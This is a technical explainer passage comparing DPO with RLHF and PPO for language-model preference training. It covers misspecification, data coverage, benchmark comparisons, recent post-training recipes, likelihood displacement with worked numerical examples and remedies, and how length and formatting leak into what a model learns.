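Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. Judges prefer B 73% of the time, so DPO raises θ until B's implicit reward is 1 higher than C's. With β = 1, this happens at θ = 1, which pushes A below C even though judges like A best. The table shows this case, the results when another pair dominates the data, and the best result RLHF could get with the same policy and an accurate reward model.

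| Training | A (best) | B | C (worst) | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 87% | 2% | 12% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF, accurate reward model | 9% for B, 66% for A | – | 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

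With an accurate reward model, RLHF gives A 66% of the time, B 9% and C 25%, whichever pair is compared most often. When most comparisons are between B and C, DPO gives the best answer less often than before training and the average reward falls, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. RLHF cannot lower the average reward if its reward model is accurate and its optimization succeeds, because leaving the policy unchanged would score better.

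The example is contrived, since real models have far more than one parameter. The general theory covers only large β, where the policy stays close to its starting point. Still, the example proves that collecting more pairs in the same proportions can't always correct DPO's errors.

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, gives every answer in the dataset an adjustable correction δ:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

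Without restrictions, the corrections could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore limits them to combinations that would not affect the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. In the example, A and B must receive equal corrections. Subtracting 1 from the true rewards gives 2, 1 and 0. These split into 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the corrections account for. The policy then moves towards A whichever pair is most common. At β = 1 it would give A 51% of the time, compared with 66% under RLHF, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large β.

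Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The model's accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These scores measure correct answers, not how well the model writes, and AuxDPO's extra variables may help for reasons unrelated to misspecification.

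RLHF has a representation problem of its own, because its reward model may be too limited. Shi and colleagues compared the best results that each method could achieve with unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

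An experiment tested this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a version of DPO that generates new answers during training. RLHF did better when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen.

With limited data, an explicit reward model may also be easier to learn than DPO's policy. The reward model only scores finished answers, whereas the policy has to account at every token for how the rest of the answer is likely to go. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$ and DPO's no faster than $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates are 69/$n$ and 1,000/$n$, ignoring constants. The reward model achieves its rate only with a training method that exploits the small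 number of relevant features, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to ordinary training.

### When the pairs miss relevant answers

The earlier example of a policy that gives unjudged insults 98% of the time shows why coverage matters. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that methods like DPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, which means the data must adequately cover the answers of every policy that training might consider. Reinforcement learning on fresh answers needs only partial coverage, which means the data must adequately cover the answers of the best policy. The difference comes from RLHF's KL penalty on fresh answers. The hybrid method described earlier, also introduced by Song and colleagues, adds this penalty to DPO.

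Xu, Fu and colleagues give a similar example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), in which the reference model never produces the unjudged answer. A policy that gives this answer 90% of the time can still minimize the DPO loss, whereas a policy trained with RLHF cannot give it. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the difference is less absolute in practice.

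Xu and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and safety. They started with a model trained on general instructions whose answers differed from those in the preference pairs. DPO raised the model's share of safe answers from 41.6% to 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5%. When they ran SFT on the dataset's safe answers first, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers, and then pairs with two safe answers, raised the share to 95.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers, scored by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. These DPO models were still much less helpful than the PPO model, according to the dataset's official scoring model.

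Coverage alone does not guarantee success either. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO can choose the wrong answer even though the starting model gives all three answers equal probability.

### When training falls short

A DPO run usually stops well before reaching the lowest loss, as the discussion of β explained. PPO can also stop short of its optimum, and its results depend heavily on the implementation. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of programming problems. The SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A researcher who had tried only the basic version could reasonably have concluded that PPO made the model worse.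 The results of comparisons between DPO and PPO therefore also depend on how well each team tuned its methods.

### The experiments of 2023

In the original paper, Rafailov and colleagues directly tested how well each method balances reward against KL divergence. They had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. They made 22 training runs across several methods, varying β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

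The weak reward model to which Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead over PPO can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. PPO should have been able to at least match DPO with that reward and the same objective, so PPO's optimization probably fell short.

Rafailov and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarize forum posts and used GPT-4 to compare each model's output with human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. PPO's win rate also fell more sharply at high temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

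DPO's lead over PPO in summarizing forum posts was not very secure. People who compared the two models' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness, but only 47% when they did not. In the dialogue experiment, the researchers compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, which they treated as a rough substitute for training their own PPO model. The results showed that DPO could compete with the PPO implementations of the time on small models, but did not establish which method was better in general.

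### The comparisons of 2024

Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their improved version of PPO. Their dialogue experiment used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and a separate reward model scored the results. Their code experiments used the 34B version of Code Llama. For CodeContests, a set of competition problems, they generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

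| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, average reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 preferred the PPO dialogue model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap is far larger in code, where DPO scored zero, but that looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model produced a lot of meaningless code. They had trained it on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on programs it had written itself. But Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO raised their model's pass rate on programming problems by about nine points.

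Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on the same pairs from five datasets, then tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher overall score for every dataset, but its average lead was only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods were almost level in factual knowledge and instruction following. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain some of their advantage there.

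The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. With the best dataset, switching to PPO raised the score to 62.2, and using a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion raised it further to 62.8.

### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

These comparisons change both the loss and the source of the training answers. PPO trains on answers that the policy has just written, while standard, or offline, DPO uses fixed pairs. As the policy changes, those pairs increasingly compare answers it would no longer give. If the policy develops a new bad habit, the pairs may contain no example of it, whereas a judge of fresh answers could reject those that show it.

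DPO can use fresh answers too. Iterative DPO creates new preference pairs after each round, and online DPO does so at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the range in between, which they call semi-online. Every few training steps, they copied the current policy into the program that generates answers. They varied how fresh the data was by changing the number of steps between copies, while keeping the DPO loss.

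They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained separate models for mathematics and chat. For mathematics, an automatic checker identified a correct and an incorrect answer for each pair. For chat, a reward model scored several answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. They also trained models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by how far its score is above the group's average. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

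| Method | Steps between copies | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never copied | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The offline pairs also came from the starting model's own answers, so the gap between offline and online DPO reflects how old the answers were, rather than a mismatch with another model's writing. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, which suggests that much of the advantage of reinforcement learning in earlier comparisons came from its fresh data. In mathematics, copying every 100 steps was enough. In chat, copying every 100 steps made training too unstable, and the evidence on shorter intervals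 is mixed. Copying every ten steps lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven points with GPT-4o as judge, but by less than one point with an older version of GPT-4.

DPO loses much of its simplicity when it trains on fresh answers, because training again needs generated text and an automatic judge. The semi-online version is easier to run than the fully online one, because the program can generate the answers for several steps in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues saw some DPO runs suddenly diverge, and had to adjust the optimizer to make this less frequent. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on chat and math together raised it to 57.3 and kept the gains in chat.

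The study covers one starting model, and other results are less encouraging. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO produced worse code models than SFT did. When their model found no correct program for a problem, they used one from the dataset as the chosen answer, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. That may account for some of the difference. Shi and colleagues proved that when the model can't represent the best policy, fresh data can't always close the gap with RLHF.

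### DPO in recent training recipes

DPO was part of the standard open post-training recipe in 2024. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, Meta used a reward model to select the best of several answers for SFT, then applied DPO, with no online reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by large-scale reinforcement learning on such problems.

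DPO remained in use alongside it. Lambert lists four families of models from the second half of 2025:

| Model | Developer | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | Hugging Face | On written-out reasoning, after SFT |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | On written-out reasoning, after SFT |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI | A length-normalised version on semi-online data, before reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | Combined with a related method in one offline stage |

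By 2026, several developers had moved to a different final stage. They train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then train one general model on its own answers to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token. Lambert and Timbers trace this method to MiMo Flash v2, released in January 2026, and report that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use it with more than ten specialists. Their outlines of the 2026 recipes don't list DPO as a stage, although it may still be used to train the specialists.

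Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many different models, and may contribute less in cleaner ones. His hypothesis is that most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. This is hard to check for the leading closed models, whose developers publish few details of their training. The published comparisons support his claim that offline DPO has a lower peak, especially in mathematics and code. They give less reason to think the DPO loss itself is the cause, since it did about as well as GRPO when both used fresh answers.

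## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training even as the loss falls. In Lambert's example from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, the margin widened while the chosen log-probability drifted down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on held-out pairs.

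The loss allows the preferred answer to become less likely because it depends only on the margin. The table extends the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, to include a policy that has made both answers less likely.

| | At the start | Chosen answer rises | Both answers fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability, chosen | −50 | −47 | −52 |
| Policy's log-probability, rejected | −48 | −53 | −60 |
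| Margin | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.313 |

The policy in the last column has the lowest loss of the three, and it makes the chosen answer about seven times less likely than it was at the start and the rejected answer about 160,000 times less likely.

### How a training step can lower both answers

Both answers depend on the same parameters, so DPO's push on one also moves the other. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out the combined effect. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes them in proportion to

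$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 2 − 5 = −3. Both fall, and the gap between them grows by 2. This happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. The difference in length matters because two identical gradients would cancel and change nothing.

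SFT on the chosen answers before DPO may make their probability more likely to fall during DPO, because a model that already predicts an answer well has a smaller gradient for it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell more sharply when they ran SFT for longer before DPO.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable, which holds if SFT has taught the reference model to reproduce the distribution of chosen answers exactly. As the section on implicit rewards explained, the average log-ratio of the reference model's own answers is minus a KL divergence, so it turns negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. Since the chosen answers have the same distribution as the reference model's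 own, their average log-probability must fall too. But if the reference model wrote both answers in each pair, only the average over all its answers has to fall, so the chosen answers can still become more likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

A log-probability of −50 is a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so one long answer loses a negligible amount of probability. The effect on other answers matters more, because the same parameter update changes many of their probabilities too. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

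To see which answers become more likely, they trained models on one-token answers, where the probabilities are large. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After brief SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps with β = 0.1, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training.

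| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "Yeah", "yes", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
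| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "No", "Never", "Maybe", and other forms of "sure" |

When the preferred and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred answer went to harmless variants, such as "yes" with a space before it. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

The reversal did not always last. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points after five steps. By step 25, nearly all the probability was on "no" with a space before it. Training can therefore pass through a state that contradicts every label, and stopping at that point leaves the model in that state.

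The preferred answer can become less likely because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden representation of the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Any other token's score rises if its vector points in a similar direction.

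Suppose each answer's vector has two numbers, one for denial and one for plainness: (2, 1) for "No", (2.5, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1), which removes most of what the two denials have in common. A step of size 1 in that direction adds 2 to the score of "Yes", leaves "No" unchanged and subtracts 1.25 from "Never". If the model started at 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", it ends at 53%, 46% and 1%. "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 59 times, as intended, but "Yes" becomes almost as likely as "No".

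These numbers are invented, but the real models have similar geometry. In Gemma 2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" measured 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it.

### A similarity score for pairs

In longer answers, the hidden representations at every token matter as well. Razin and colleagues combined them into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts the chosen answer's tokens, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

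$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score restates the earlier condition under which the chosen answer becomes less likely, using hidden representations instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the answer's probability. The score is an approximation that needs testing, because its derivation treats hidden representations as freely adjustable and replaces varying coefficients with 1, although nearly a third of the measured coefficients were negative.

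The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, by CHES score. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained the same three models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ordering the groups by score exactly matched ordering them by how far the chosen answers' likelihood fell, for every model. The highest-scoring pairs produced severe displacement, while the chosen answers in the lowest-scoring pairs became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

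The score also depends on the answers' lengths. Hidden representations of different answers tend to point in broadly similar directions, so if the rejected answer is twice as long as the chosen one, the sum of its representations can be about twice as large, which makes the score positive. A normalised version divides by the lengths to remove this effect.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

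In one experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse unsafe requests more often. They had each model write two answers to each of 435 requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model identified the refusals, which became the chosen answers. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

Gemma and Llama already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote it afterwards.

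This differs from deliberately training a model to give harmful answers, because no pair was meant to favour compliance over refusal. Training on only the pairs with two compliant answers also lowered the refusal rate, so the pairs with two refusals were not the only cause. The researchers used a high learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was the highest that kept training stable and ten times Zephyr's peak rate. The result shows that DPO can undo a model's refusals by accident, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

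They then tried three changes: adding an SFT term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores (about 18 pairs), and using "gold" pairs, in which human raters had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
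| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

In the third row, filtering raised the refusal rate even though the chosen refusals still became far less likely. The probability presumably went to other refusals. A fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

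### Squeezing towards the likeliest token

Ren and Sutherland explain the fall differently, by looking at what happens when training pushes down a token that is already unlikely. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens, A to D, probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one gradient step of size 1 pushes down D. The step raises the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability, so the new probabilities are 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. A's gain comes mostly from B and C, because D had so little probability to begin with. They call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model would rarely write the rejected answer, which is common when other models wrote the pairs.

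In experiments on Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of both all became less likely during DPO. The total log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63. This shift strengthens whatever the model already favoured and may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability in a small Pythia model.

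Jian and colleagues found a milder case with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They trained a small Qwen model to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. The correct answers became more likely, but so did the answer that had been most likely before training, which was in neither group.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the full explanation. If B is the chosen token in the four-token example, the push up on B cancels the side effects of the push down on D, so A and C keep their scores and B rises to 41%. They proved that with one-token answers and a fixed hidden representation, the chosen answer never becomes less likely. Real answers are longer, so the two pushes act after different text and need not cancel. The hidden representations also change. The two accounts probably describe parts of the same process.

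### Collapse onto a single token

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (October 2026) described a more extreme failure in *ECHO*. They trained Llama 2 7B on ranked lists of answers about driving, using a loss that compares average log-probabilities per token. The model ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample. The same loss led to collapse in 14 of 17 base models.

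They traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden representation that is nearly the same for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected answers. The shift lowers both scores by similar amounts, so the margin hardly changes and the loss does little to stop it. The shift also raises the score of some token. Once that increase exceeds the lead of the token the model would normally have written, the model writes the raised token instead. Unlike the tokens that gain from squeezing, this token can start out extremely improbable.

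The evidence that this shift caused the collapse is strong. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's scores cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0%.

Ordinary DPO did not collapse when Li and colleagues compared several losses on Llama 2 7B, starting from the base model and training on UltraFeedback pairs. The second column gives the gap in log-probability per token at which each loss's gradient is close to zero.

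| Loss | Gap per token | Degenerate samples | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

SimPO's win rate in the third row was low because the trained model produced strings of unrelated words, most of which were not counted as degenerate. When training started from an SFT model, the win rate was much higher, at 63%.

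Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made no difference, so the reference model is not what protects DPO. DPO sums log-ratios over the whole answer, and its gradient is close to zero once the total gap reaches about 5/β, or 50 at β = 0.1. Over an average answer of 182 tokens, that is less than 0.3 per token. For a ten-token answer, it is 5 per token, more than SimPO's 2.4. The experiments did not include answers this short, so they don't show whether DPO is safe there.

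### When the chosen answer should fall

"Chosen" only means better than one alternative. In the earlier example with plain, playful and insulting answers, the judges liked insults best. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective gives the playful answer 5.7% of the time, down from 9% under the reference model. The playful answer therefore becomes less likely even though it is the chosen answer when paired with the plain one. In general, the optimal policy lowers the probability of any answer whose reward is below β log Z(x), regardless of how many other answers it beats.

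*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single DPO training step makes an answer more likely if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the model predicts 70%.

This matters when weak models wrote the chosen answers. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, SFT harmed the model by training it to imitate such answers, and forcing the chosen answers to become more likely would bring back some of that imitation.

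The preference pairs don't show which unlisted answers should gain the probability that the preferred answer loses. In open conversation, many answers are acceptable, so a drop in the preferred answer's probability is often harmless, as the success of models like Zephyr suggests. In mathematics, most of the alternatives are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and links this to displacement.

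### Remedies

The most direct remedy adds an SFT term, $-\alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

$$m - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r(x, y_w)\big)$$

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) criticises both and proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture, $\lambda \pi + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lowering the rejected answer's probability can then reduce the loss only by a limited amount, because the reference model's term in the mixture stays fixed.

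The next table applies each loss to the pair from the start of this section, with β = 0.1, α = 1, λ = 5 for DPO-Positive and λ = 0.5 for Bounded-DPO. The column headings give the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers.

| Loss | −50, −48 (start) | −52, −60 | −52, −70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| DPO with SFT term | 50.693 | 52.313 | 52.127 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
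| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.761 | 0.761 |

DPO-Positive removes the benefit of the first fall, but a larger drop in the rejected answer's probability restores it. The SFT term and Bounded-DPO penalize both falls. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's probability can't drop below $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference value as long as the Bounded-DPO loss keeps decreasing.

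With these settings, the SFT term makes training mostly imitation, because its push on the chosen answer is always 1, while DPO's is never stronger than 0.1. A much smaller α may not stop the chosen answer's probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an SFT term largely suppressed displacement, but it has no run without the term for comparison. In *ECHO*, neither the SFT term nor DPO-Positive fixed the cause of the collapse. With the per-token loss, 71% and 81% of the displaced probability still went to a single token, although only 2% of samples were degenerate with the SFT term, compared with 24% with DPO-Positive.

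Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for leaving the reference model. Their SquaredPO divides β by each answer's probability ratio, so β grows as an answer becomes less likely. If the rejected log-probability falls by 3 and the chosen one stays put, the margin is 6.0 instead of DPO's 0.3, and training on that pair nearly stops. They trained Llama 3 8B on forum-post summaries and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the result to the starting model:

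| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline. When a chosen answer's probability fell in the first pass, it kept falling in each of the next three passes 99.6% of the time under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. However, neither method improved much on the starting model.

Another remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. Ren and Sutherland found that this weakened squeezing, because the rejected answers were no longer improbable. The model was slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO its answers won 69% of comparisons with the usual procedure when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% when Claude was. The bilevel method of Jian and colleagues trains with SFT and DPO together and penalises the policy when the rejected answer's gradient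 is longer than the chosen one's. By the formula above, a small step can't make the chosen answer less likely if its gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's. Jian and colleagues report better reasoning and summaries than with DPO. Cal-DPO uses a calibrated loss to stop the chosen answer's implicit reward from declining.

Filtering by CHES score needs no new loss and did best in the refusal experiment, but its value for general chat data is untested. It could also discard useful pairs, because it removes pairs whose answers are too similar. Geng and colleagues greatly changed a model's use of headings by training on pairs of answers that differed by a single heading.

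There is little evidence that any of these changes should replace DPO by default. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of which beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. The case for using a remedy is strongest where few answers are acceptable, as in mathematics or refusals. A trainer can check for the problem by reading samples from the trained model.

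## What a model learns from the choice of preference pairs

A preference pair records which answer a judge preferred, but not why. A DPO step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with equal strength, so the effects of their shared features tend to cancel. The model learns from whatever differs between the two answers, including differences the judge never noticed.

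The gradients of a shared opening cancel exactly. If both answers to the question about cats begin "Cats push things off tables because", each of these tokens follows the same text in both answers and so has the same gradient. Once the answers diverge, a word that appears in both follows different text, so its gradients cancel only partly.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate how little a single choice reveals with the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student chose Brown for its small classes or the liberal arts, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model lacks this common sense, so it treats every difference its features represent as an equally plausible reason.

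### Separating humour from length

Suppose a trainer wants a funnier model and collects pairs in which the funny answer is also longer and more informal. To simplify, treat the implicit reward that DPO learns as a weighted sum of humour, length and informality, where all three weights start at zero. The chosen answer is 1 higher than the rejected one on each feature, so every training step raises the three weights equally. When the margin reaches 3, each weight is 1, and the implicit reward is higher for a long, informal, dull answer than for a short, formal, funny one.

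The trainer can avoid this by matching the answers in length and tone, for example by writing a plain answer and then rewriting it with a joke. If rewriting is too expensive, the trainer can add pairs in which a short, formal, funny answer beats a long, chatty, dull one. The effects on length and informality then cancel across the dataset. The table gives the weights once the margin on every training pair is 3.

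| Training pairs | Humour | Length | Informality | Margin of a short, formal joke over a long, chatty, dull answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny answers are longer and more informal | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The same, plus equally many pairs with length and tone reversed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Answers differ only in humour | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In a real network the weights would grow unevenly. Length is easier to detect than humour, so it would probably account for more of the margin. There is some evidence that matching works. When Geng and colleagues trained on pairs with equal numbers of headings, the model's use of headings barely changed. Having one model write both answers also helps because it removes differences between authors. But closely matched pairs are more prone to likelihood displacement.

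*Shallow Preference Signals* reports that much of what distinguishes preferred answers is in their early tokens. Models trained on only the first half of each answer, or less, did about as well as those trained on full answers, and sometimes better. Stock openings like "Great question" are therefore a particular risk.

### Length and formatting

The best-known unintended lesson is length. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO exploits this. Their remedy, R-DPO, adds a length term to the margin $m$:

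$$m + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The added term attributes part of each preference to length, which leaves less for the policy to learn. With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.5 in DPO. Training therefore relies more on pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter answer.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human judges and GPT-4 both favour long responses, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 also favours emojis and hyperlinks, which humans do not. Replacing human judges with GPT-4 therefore changes what a model learns from the pairs, just as using votes from users can teach it to refuse less.

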